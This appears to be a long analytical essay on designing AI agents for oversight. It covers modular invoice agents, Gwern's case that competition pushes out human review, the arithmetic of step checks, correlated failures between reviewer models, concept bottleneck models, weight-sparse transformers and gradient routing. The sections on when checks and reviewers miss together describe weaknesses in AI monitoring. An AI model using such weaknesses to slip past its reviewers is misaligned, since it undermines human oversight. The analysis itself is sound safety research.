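Designers may also draw the boundaries between modules in the wrong places. Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, "and by a large margin". Sutton argues that computation keeps getting cheaper, so within a few years a general method that uses far more of it overtakes one built on human knowledge. Researchers usually favor building in human knowledge because they work as if computing power were fixed. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He recommends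 building in only the methods that can discover structure, not people's ideas about what the structure is.

This argument counts against some modular designs much more than others. Using only four fields in the invoice agent assumes that nothing else on an invoice matters, which is the kind of assumption Sutton expects to become a handicap. Giving the bank login to a separate piece of software limits what the planner can do without assuming anything about invoices, and a better planner will send that software better proposals. So Sutton's lesson is a reason to expect narrow, hand-designed interfaces to lose more performance over time, but it has little bearing on separate permissions.

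It also generalises from selected fields. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, reprinted the essay and asked how wide a range of problems it covers. Self-driving cars are a closer test, since companies have built both kinds of system for the same roads.

### Gwern's argument for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that competition favours agent AIs, which act by themselves, over tool AIs, which only give answers that people review and carry out.

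Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one stage of a process helps less and less as the other stages come to dominate the total time. Suppose a model and a human reviewer each take 60 seconds per decision. Even an infinitely fast model could only double the pace. If a new model takes 6 seconds, the review accounts for 91 percent of the time, which makes it much more tempting to remove. People can also make the results worse. Gwern reports that in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, victories from about 2007 increasingly came from exploiting the human partner's mistakes.

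Gwern also claims that agents learn better because they can choose what to look at. For example, a learner trying to find the point on a scale where "safe" turns into "unsafe", to within one part in a thousand, needs on the order of a thousand randomly chosen examples. If it can pick each example, it can keep halving the interval and needs about ten. In the invoice agent, the reader extracts its fields before the planner knows what will matter, and the planner can't go back for a second look. Letting the planner request an extra field would recover some of the loss but would also reopen a small channel for attacks.

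Finally, Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so the best agent can't be worse than the best tool. The theorem about summaries has the same form, and so does the case for end-to-end training, since a jointly trained system could in principle reproduce any set of separately trained parts. In all these cases, the undivided system includes the divided one as a special case. None of these arguments establishes that training will find the better system with the data and money available. In Glasmachers's experiments, for example, end-to-end training learned inefficiently or failed. Gwern acknowledges this limitation. His proof assumes enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and he accepts that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

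Gwern criticizes having a human approve every action, which is different from dividing work among AI modules. An AI reviewer can get faster along with the planner, and the four-part invoice agent can take actions worth up to $5,000 each. Gwern also concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters or correlated failures may slow the adoption of agents, although he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

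### Near-decomposability

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made the classic argument on the other side in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He describes two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, the unfinished piece on the bench falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora makes stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses the work on a few parts at most when he is interrupted.

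Simon estimates that, with a 1 percent chance of interruption as each part is added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. His method ignores most of the time Hora spends on groups he does finish. An exact calculation gives a ratio of about 2,000, because Tempus must place some 2.3 million parts per finished watch and Hora about 1,170. Hora's advantage is very large either way, but it depends on interruptions destroying unfinished work. For an AI agent, the equivalent is an unnoticed error that forces it to start again.

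Simon's other example is closer to a check. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a burglar trying combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500. The clicks help only because each dial's correct setting doesn't depend on the other dials. A function in a computer program can often be tested separately in the same way, but the first chapter of a strategy often can't be reviewed separately because its quality depends on the rest.

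Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions inside its parts are strong and those between parts are weak, though not negligible. His example is a well-insulated building with walls that insulate well between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. After a few hours, every cubicle in a room has almost the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. One thermometer per room is then enough to describe the building's temperatures. In such a system, each part behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the others only through an aggregate, such as their average temperature.

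This gives a condition under which a narrow interface reduces performance only slightly. The summary still loses information, as Liu and colleagues prove, but the lost details have almost no effect on the other parts. Invoices come close to meeting the condition, because whether a bill is due depends on a few fields and the purchase order. Conversation doesn't, at least when the interface is a transcript, because a good reply can depend on the speaker's tone. Simon admits that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all conceivable ones, but he argues that they are common in nature, partly because systems with stable parts have had time to evolve. That is some reason to expect them among everyday tasks, but a given task may not divide where the designer wants it to.

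Dividing a system also brings gains when the work splits cleanly. Twelve copies of a model can look up twelve suppliers in the time one copy takes to look up one. Together they use as many tokens as one copy doing all twelve lookups, plus those needed to merge the answers. The module that makes payments can be ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to run and doesn't misread numbers. A divided system is also easier to repair. If a chain of ten modules produces a reproducible error, engineers can find the faulty module in at most four inspections by checking the middle interface and repeatedly halving the range.

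### The arithmetic of chains and checks

Catching errors early probably brings the largest of these gains. Suppose a task has ten steps, each step succeeds 98 percent of the time, and any error ruins the result. If errors are independent, the whole task succeeds about 82 percent of the time (0.98¹⁰). A check after each step that catches and repairs 80 percent of errors would cut the error rate per step from 2 percent to 0.4 percent and raise the task's success rate to about 96 percent (0.996¹⁰).

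The cost of checking depends on what happens after a false alarm. Suppose a task has ten steps at ten cents each, each check costs three cents, and the checks wrongly flag 5 percent of correct steps, which the agent then repeats successfully. The checks add 30 cents per task and the repeated steps about 6.5 cents. Checking produces 14 more successes per 100 tasks, so it pays for itself once a failed task costs more than about $2.50. That makes checks easy to justify when a failure means a wrongly paid invoice, but harder to justify for a rough draft that someone will rewrite anyway.

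If a false alarm instead ends the task, checks that wrongly stop more than about 1.6 percent of correct steps make the system complete fewer tasks than it would without checks.

| Ten-step task, 98% reliable steps | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| No checks | 81.7% |
| Check after each step, false alarms only cause a repeat | 96.1% |
| Check after each step, 1% false alarms, each ends the task | 87.0% |
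| Check after each step, 2% false alarms, each ends the task | 78.8% |
| One check at the end that repairs 80% of failed tasks | 96.3% |

The last row shows that a single final check does as well as ten, provided it is just as good at finding a mistake somewhere in the whole task. Early checks reduce rework. With them, real errors lead to about 0.16 repeated steps per task, against almost 1.5 if a failed final check means starting over. Early checks can also stop a payment before it leaves the bank, which a final check can't.

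Real chains won't match these figures exactly. A later step sometimes corrects an earlier one, and an early mistake sometimes makes every later step worse, as experiments on teams of agents have measured. The 80 percent is the most doubtful figure, because a check that catches 80 percent of the random errors a developer plants to test it may catch a different share of the errors that this particular model makes in use.

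### When two checks fail together

Suppose two checks each miss a share *m* of bad cases, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same cases. The share that gets past both is

*m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*)

If each check misses 10 percent, together they miss 1 percent when *r* is 0 and 5.5 percent when *r* is 0.5. The same formula follows from a model that Liu and colleagues use for groups of agents. Applied here, the two checks behave as a single check with probability *r*, missing a share *m*, and otherwise act independently, missing *m*². In this model, adding more checks cannot push the joint miss rate below *r* × *m*, which is 5 percent when *r* is 0.5.

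Correlation between two checks' misses matters more as the checks improve. When each check misses 1 percent of cases, a correlation of 0.5 makes joint misses about 50 times as common as they would be if the misses were independent, compared with 5.5 times when each misses 10 percent. The safety case for a very reliable pair of checks therefore depends almost entirely on how independent they are.

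A weaker reviewer can be the better choice for the same reason. Suppose the planner misses 10 percent of bad plans, and a reviewer that is a copy of the same model also misses 10 percent, with a correlation of 0.8 between their misses. Together they miss 8.2 percent. If the reviewer is instead a different model that misses 20 percent, but with a correlation of only 0.3, the joint rate falls to 5.6 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that a firm may gain by using its second-choice model as the reviewer.

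In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and goes with the majority. Engineers once hoped that versions written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

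Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The same faults appeared in programs from both universities, so common teaching at one of them can't explain the result.

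Advocates of the method objected to Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the two researchers accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson had originally concluded that voting may still work, though less well than independence predicts, and that their result might not extend to other programs.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry tests. On a million further tests, there were 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and more than two thirds of the possible groups never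 failed. With independent failures, the average group would have failed less than once. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weak points in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had concluded that their version of the specification was not to blame. If the newer diagnosis is right, a reviewer and a planner that read the same ambiguous company policy may make the same mistake even if nothing else connects them.

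*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested voting among programs written by twelve models for 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, about 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of that expected gain.

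Language models also share errors outside programming. On questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. These correlations should not be used directly in the formula above, because they describe the size and direction of forecasting errors rather than whether a check misses something. A surprising event also makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

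Models agree on multiple-choice questions partly because some wrong options attract nearly all of them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by using the other models to estimate how often any two wrong answers would coincide. It finds that the amount two models differ in how they generate answers predicts how often they fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors coincide more between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. This is more troubling for designers, because the strongest available planner and reviewer are likely to share more blind spots than two mediocre models would.

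### When more agents help under a fixed budget

The theory of Liu and colleagues predicts whether a fixed budget is better spent on one agent or on many. It accounts for shared errors, lossy messages, and the context window, which is the amount of text a model can read at once. If a coordinator can read 200,000 tokens and each report takes 2,000, it can read reports from at most 100 agents. A larger team needs layers, in which small groups vote and pass their result upward.

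Each layer has two opposing effects. Majority voting strengthens a weak signal, while lost information and shared errors weaken it. For agents only slightly better than chance, one layer multiplies the bias by

α = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × *g*)

where γ is the fraction of the bias that survives a message, ρ is the correlation of errors within a group, and *g* is the gain from a vote among independent agents. For groups of five, *g* is 1.875. If α is above 1, accuracy grows from layer to layer up to some ceiling. If α is 1 or less, every layer makes the answer worse, and a deep enough team ends up tossing a coin. With γ at 0.6, groups of five cross that line when ρ reaches about 0.24. So a moderate amount of shared error can turn a useful hierarchy into a harmful one.

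A team should be compared with a single agent given the same budget, because a larger budget improves the single agent too. Liu and colleagues assume that one agent's bias grows as its budget raised to a power β, and show that the team's grows as the number of agents raised to a power *s* = log α / log *b*, where *b* is the group size. Adding agents is better only if *s* exceeds β and the budget is above a minimum, since messages also use tokens. For groups of five with γ at 0.9 and ρ at 0.2, α is 1.53 and *s* is 0.26. A large enough team then beats the single agent if β is 0.2, but no team does if β is 0.3. For simple majority votes, *s* can't exceed 0.5 whatever the group size, so teams are poorly suited to tasks on which one agent gains quickly from extra thinking time.

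Strong agents have less to gain from voting in such a hierarchy. In the same example, the hierarchy's accuracy cannot exceed about 98.6 percent. Agents that are each right 99 percent of the time would do slightly worse together than any one of them would alone, because transmission adds more errors than voting removes.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory only in simulations that share its assumptions, so the results confirm the mathematics but not its fit to real agents. The theory also describes identical agents voting on one yes-or-no question, which is different from one agent proposing a payment and another being able to block it. The model leaves out the benefit of withholding the bank login. Liu and colleagues suggest treating review and debate as ways of lowering ρ or raising γ that use extra tokens. That is a sensible way to decide what to measure, but it doesn't support a precise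 forecast for a four-part agent.

### Which premises can be tested

The proofs about summaries and agents hold by construction, so no experiment will refute them. Experiments can still test whether the advantage the proofs allow appears in systems that people can train and afford.

| Argument | Premise in doubt | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces lose information; near-decomposability | Whether the lost details matter to the other parts | Give the planner the original as well as the summary and compare results |
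| Separate training misses the final goal | Module scores don't track the final result | Train the same modules separately and together |
| The bitter lesson | Extra computation erodes the advantage of designed structure | Compare both designs at several training budgets |
| Gwern's argument | Review takes a growing share of time, and buyers abandon it | Time each stage as models improve; watch what buyers choose |
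| Chains and checks | Errors are independent across steps, and the catch rate holds in use | Log every step and score the check on the model's own errors |
| Two checks | Their misses are weakly correlated | Run both on the same bad cases |
| Fixed-budget theory | α and β, measured in advance, predict the winner | Estimate them on one set of tasks, then compare equal budgets on another |

The test in the first row is especially useful because the opposing arguments disagree about a single measurable quantity. The bitter lesson is the hardest argument to test, because its defenders can always reply that the decisive increase in computation hasn't happened yet.

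Testing can easily disprove that two checks fail independently when their error rates are high, but confirming independence is practically impossible when the rates are very low. Butler and Finelli of NASA made this point about software on which lives depend in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two checks each miss one attack in a thousand and fail independently, both will miss the same attack one time in a million. To show with 95 percent confidence that the joint miss rate is that low, a tester would need about three million attacks without a single joint miss. If each check misses 10 percent, 300 attacks are enough to be informative, since a tester would expect about 3 joint misses if the checks were independent and 16 or 17 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

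## Experiments on networks trained to be readable

An interface can also sit inside a single network. In a concept bottleneck model, the first part of the network turns an input, such as an x-ray, into scores for concepts that people named in advance. The second part computes the answer from those scores alone. Liu and colleagues' theorem about summaries applies here too, so the best answer from the scores can't beat the best answer from the whole x-ray. How much worse the answer from the scores is in practice depends on the concepts and the task.

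### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried the design on two tasks. One network grades the severity of osteoarthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays, and another decides which of 200 species a photographed bird belongs to. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reused both tasks. Its x-ray network has ten concepts that doctors use for grading, and its bird network has 112, such as whether the wing is red.

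Suppose the x-ray network had only three concepts, each scored from 0 to 3: bone spurs, narrowing of the joint and hardening of the bone. With invented weights, the second part might calculate

grade = 0.5 × spurs + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.2 × hardening

For a knee with scores of 2, 1 and 0, this gives 1.6, which rounds to grade 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. A radiologist who thinks the narrowing is severe can change its score from 1 to 3, which raises the result to 2.8, or grade 3. With an ordinary network, the radiologist could only accept or reject the final grade. But nobody can see how the first part of the network arrived at that 1.

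Koh and colleagues reported accuracy competitive with standard networks on both tasks. Their networks also identified the concepts more accurately than a common alternative, which fits a simple classifier to a finished network to find the concepts inside it. The strict design probably loses some accuracy on harder tasks, since *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that later versions relax the bottleneck to recover it.

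Labels add to the cost, and low-cost labels can defeat the purpose. In the bird data, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, even if the photograph doesn't show the feature. A network can then score well on the concepts by identifying the species first and predicting the features labelled for that species, so the concepts don't explain how it identified the bird. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes newer designs in which a language model proposes concepts from the names of the categories. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, object that such fixed lists limit what the network can discover in a particular dataset.

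### Information that leaks past the concepts

The accuracy figures can make the design look better than it is, because a concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named after. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose the score for bone spurs is 0.90 on knees of grade 3 and 0.91 on knees of grade 4. A person reads both as "spurs present", but the second part of the network can use the difference to tell the grades apart.

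*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates leakage on artificial data whose concepts have no bearing on the answer. A network that passed on fractional scores still reached high accuracy, which could only have come from leakage. When the experimenters rounded every score to yes or no, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, as it should with irrelevant concepts. Rounding also discards real uncertainty, so they ran the first part of the network many times with random variation, rounded each result and averaged. That restored some accuracy on tasks where uncertainty about the concepts mattered.

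Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so it is easy to miss. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for it by training one classifier on the network's concept scores and another on the true concepts. If the first does better, the scores contain information beyond the concepts. But a network can also get a low leakage score by bypassing its concepts. One of four designs in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored almost zero because it predicted the answer from the image instead. Cagliyan and colleagues avoid fractional scores by having one model describe the image in ordinary sentences and giving a classifier only that text.

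To measure how much performance a network loses by being readable, an experimenter would have to compare a standard network with a bottleneck network that doesn't leak. When a leaky bottleneck network matches a standard one, some of its accuracy may come from information that nobody can read.

### Rudin's argument

In the 2019 essay *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that accuracy and interpretability often don't conflict. Rudin's case was strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as a defendant's age and number of past offences. On such data, short lists of rules often predicted as well as neural networks did. For images, Rudin could point only to a few early designs, including networks that compare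 parts of a picture with stored examples.

The invoice agent contains both kinds of problem. A short list of rules might well be enough to decide whether to pay, given four fields and a purchase order. It wouldn't be enough to read those fields from a scanned page, because a pixel means nothing by itself.

Later tests on raw data give Rudin's claim mixed support. The x-ray and bird results extend it to images, though leakage is a reason for doubt. For text, two large experiments made different things readable and had very different results. OpenAI's researchers needed at least a hundred times the usual computation, while Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, reported a small fixed penalty.

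### Weight-sparse transformers

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons, which combine the information at a single token. Both read from and write to a shared set of channels. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every neuron connects to every channel. According to the superposition hypothesis, such a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. This would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things.

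At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers with very few connections to spread a concept over (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, their program kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then fewer and fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The program also held three quarters of the network's internal signals at zero. The training data was all Python code, most of it deliberately varied in style and some of it especially simple and repetitive.

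The researchers then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to choose a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. In another, it has to choose whether to close one bracket or two. A third tests whether it remembers if a variable holds a set or a piece of text.

For each task, the researchers pruned the network to look for the smallest part, called a circuit, that could still do the job. The pruning procedure learned an on-off switch for every neuron and channel, and froze whatever it switched off at its average value. The target was a fixed error on the task, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. Circuits from sparse models had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit from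 a network, performance on the task collapsed.

### How the network closes a quotation mark

In the quotation task, a string opens with a bracket and either a double or a single quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind. Gao and colleagues traced the process as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. It detects that a string has begun.
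2. A second neuron in the same layer is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer looks back for the place where the first neuron was active.
4. The head copies the second neuron's value from there to the end of the string. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons or channels) and 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the network, so 32 of them play no part in this task. The circuit describes the computation itself, unlike a chain of thought, which is only text that a model produces along the way.

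The bracket task is a stronger test because the researchers used the circuit to predict the model's mistakes. To determine how deeply a list is nested, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. In a simplified example, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to close too few brackets after a long list, and it did. They could also cause mistakes by putting unmatched brackets in a comment earlier in the code. Long lists caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability as well, so the circuit revealed something about ordinary networks too.

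Gao and colleagues picked three circuits that looked simple to study by hand, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

### Why sparse weights are so expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable capability. If cost scales with computation, the sparse counterpart of a dense model that costs $100,000 to train would cost $10 million to $100 million, and each answer would cost at least 100 times as much.

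A network whose few nonzero weights are scattered at random runs inefficiently on AI chips, because these chips get their speed from multiplying large, solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply these blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for all the other units combined. Scattered weights don't form solid blocks, so the fast units spend most of their time multiplying by zero. The slower units are the better choice only when fewer than 1 percent of the weights are nonzero. A chip designed for sparse networks would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place, and that wiring takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic.

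Training is also wasteful, because it calculates corrections for all the weights, including those it is about to set to zero, and leaves many neurons doing nothing. Gao and colleagues think better software and training methods could reduce these losses considerably. They also found that a wider network with the same number of nonzero weights is both more capable and easier to read, so increasing size removes part of the trade-off between capability and readability. Nevertheless, they conclude that such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

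Leo Gao, the first author, is blunter in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calling the expense of training a "terrible cost". Gao sees having to train readable models from scratch as a drawback worth tolerating because the circuits are so clean. On that view, a sparse model is a tool for research, so the expense of training it matters less than it would for a product.

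Size is another obstacle. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. One follow-up, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), reaches about that limit. Its networks predict steps in formal mathematical proofs and have about 416 million weights. The sparsest version sets 90 percent of them to zero, leaving about 42 million.

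### Bridges to ordinary networks

If frontier models stay dense, a sparse model is useful mainly for understanding them. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two with bridges, which are small translators trained to convert a dense model's internal signals into a sparse model's and back at every layer. In one test, they gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A second test, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary, and both tests used hand-picked signals in a four-layer model.

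Another approach starts from a trained model and makes only its attention sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found that, on two tasks, the attention heads that mattered most afterwards overlapped by only 40 to 50 percent with those that mattered most before. The experimenters expected this, since they wanted the training to reorganise the model into something simpler. But it means an auditor who reads the simplified model learns only partly about the original.

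Retraining may not always be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, finds that an ordinary language model's computation can be described about as compactly using its neurons as using sparse autoencoders, the separate networks that researchers often train to extract concepts. If so, ordinary models already have some of the advantage of sparse training, though Gao and colleagues found that circuits in dense models were 16 times larger than in sparse ones.

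### Are the circuits real?

A small circuit that gives the right answers may not be how the full network gets them. Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the third gave a weaker result. But Drori also used the pruning procedure to look for a circuit that did something absurd, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

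In another test, the model had to pick "him" or "her" in sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged". Drori pruned the model using only sentences about one man and one woman. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81 percent of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong. They apparently relied on a shortcut that the full model didn't, such as choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's.

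Drori blames the pruning procedure and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. The problem may also be milder in the OpenAI circuits, because Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average, which produced smaller and perhaps less faithful circuits. Still, the 16-fold figure measures the size of the smallest circuits that pruning can find, and Drori's results show that this size can be a poor guide to how simple the network is.

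Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid this problem by studying one weight at a time, with no task and no pruning. They delete a weight, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. A rule might be "inside a number that begins with 2". They then put the weight back only where the rule applies. The rule passes if this restores at least 75 percent of the weight's effect and putting the weight back everywhere else restores at most 25 percent. It must also hold on ten new samples of text.

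| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable short rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

In the fairest comparison, between Drori's two models, sparse training made a weight about six times as likely to have a simple explanation. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, about a quarter had one. This is good evidence that sparsity makes networks more readable, and it doesn't depend on the pruning procedure. These results also mean that about 85 to 90 percent of the nonzero weights in the most readable language models available have no reliable short description.

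### A language model built on named concepts

Guide Labs took the concept bottleneck to a much larger scale. Madsen and colleagues describe its model Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. An annotation system first labelled the training text with about 33,000 named concepts, a step that ordinary training doesn't need. Just before the model chooses a token, a concept module splits its internal state into three parts: named concepts, a larger set of unnamed concepts that the model found for itself, and a remainder. Each possible token's score is the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

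In a made-up example, the word "goal" gets 2.1 points from the concept "football", 0.6 from an unnamed concept and 0.3 from the remainder. A user can see that "football" contributes most of the 3.0 total, and can switch that concept off to see what the model would write without it.

To measure how much the concept module reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computation. They report a small penalty that stays constant with scale. Their data are evidence against a large, growing penalty but don't measure the small one precisely. Taken literally, the fitted curves imply that with unlimited computation, models with the module would predict text better than those without it, which is hard to believe. Madsen and colleagues suggest that part of the distortion arises because the module makes up 89 percent of a model with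 10 million weights but only 4 percent of Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest models with the module at a large disadvantage, so performance seems to improve unusually fast with model size.

Steerling-8B has no full-size counterpart without the concept module, so the company compared it with other developers' models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

| Model | Average on 7 tests, before instruction training | Average on 6 tests, after instruction training |
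|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling-8B scores about 11 percent below the average of the other models. After instruction training, it scores about 26 percent below their average on a different set of tests. The comparison doesn't show how much of either gap comes from readability and how much from less computation, different data and less experience with this type of model. It does show that a readable model can be useful at this size. But all the comparison models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so a buyer who chose Steerling-8B over the best available system would give up far more performance than the table suggests.

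The remainder is the clearest sign of a trade-off. Madsen and colleagues kept it because a trial showed that forcing everything through the concepts reduced capability too much. In the finished model, about 11 percent of the contributions to each token's score still come from the remainder, and part of the other 89 percent comes from unnamed concepts. Instruction training also increased the overlap between the named and unnamed concepts, which makes the named ones a less complete guide to what the model is using.

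Even a perfect concept module would explain only the last step. The 8-billion-weight transformer underneath is as opaque as any other, and Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the whole model is understandable. Guide Labs added a readable layer to the end of an ordinary network, while OpenAI's researchers restricted every connection in theirs, which probably explains most of the difference in how much performance the two approaches lose. If Steerling-8B ran the invoice agent, an auditor might learn that the concept "overdue payment" drove a decision, but not why the model classified the payment as overdue.

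### From small models to large ones

A small model can show that a readable solution to a task exists and suggest where larger models will fail, as the bracket trick did. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models tend to do badly on the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starting points. This gives some reason to hope that sparse and dense models share the same mechanisms, though two systems can make similar mistakes for different reasons.

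Small experiments are less reliable for predicting performance losses and side effects. Guide Labs chose a training schedule that had looked slightly better in tests with about 1 billion weights. In the full run, that schedule hid too much of the text from the model, whose score on a broad test of knowledge then fell by about a quarter from its peak. The named and unnamed concepts also became entangled late in training, which the smaller tests hadn't revealed. The company repaired much of the damage with further training.

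The tasks may matter even more than the size of the models. Choosing between two quotation marks follows a simple rule, so a simple circuit can do it. In a comment on Gao's forum announcement of the paper (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve much more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex things in ways that can't be described simply, in which case no amount of computation would make them readable.

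They suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and looking for mechanisms that also occur in frontier models. They also suggest attaching a sparse model to a frontier model for one narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusing a request, which would limit the loss of efficiency to the part that most needs an explanation. A developer who only wants to remove or lock a dangerous skill may not need to understand how it works, as long as training has put it in a known place. Methods such as gradient routing aim to do this.

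## Experiments on networks with removable compartments

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight, so a model trained on text about viruses may store what it learns anywhere in the network. In gradient routing, a developer labels some of the training text to control which weights each example can change. The model still uses the whole network to predict the next token in labeled text, but the training program updates only the weights in a chosen compartment. After training, the developer can set those weights to zero, which removes the knowledge if the method has worked.

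Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Their network compressed each picture into 32 numbers and redrew the picture from them. During training, they routed corrections from the digits 0–4 to one half of the numbers and corrections from 5–9 to the other half. A separate decoder that saw only the half for 5–9 could redraw those digits but drew nearly the same shape for every digit from 0 to 4. Ordinary training doesn't produce this separation, and even a network trained on only five of the digits can redraw the other five quite well.

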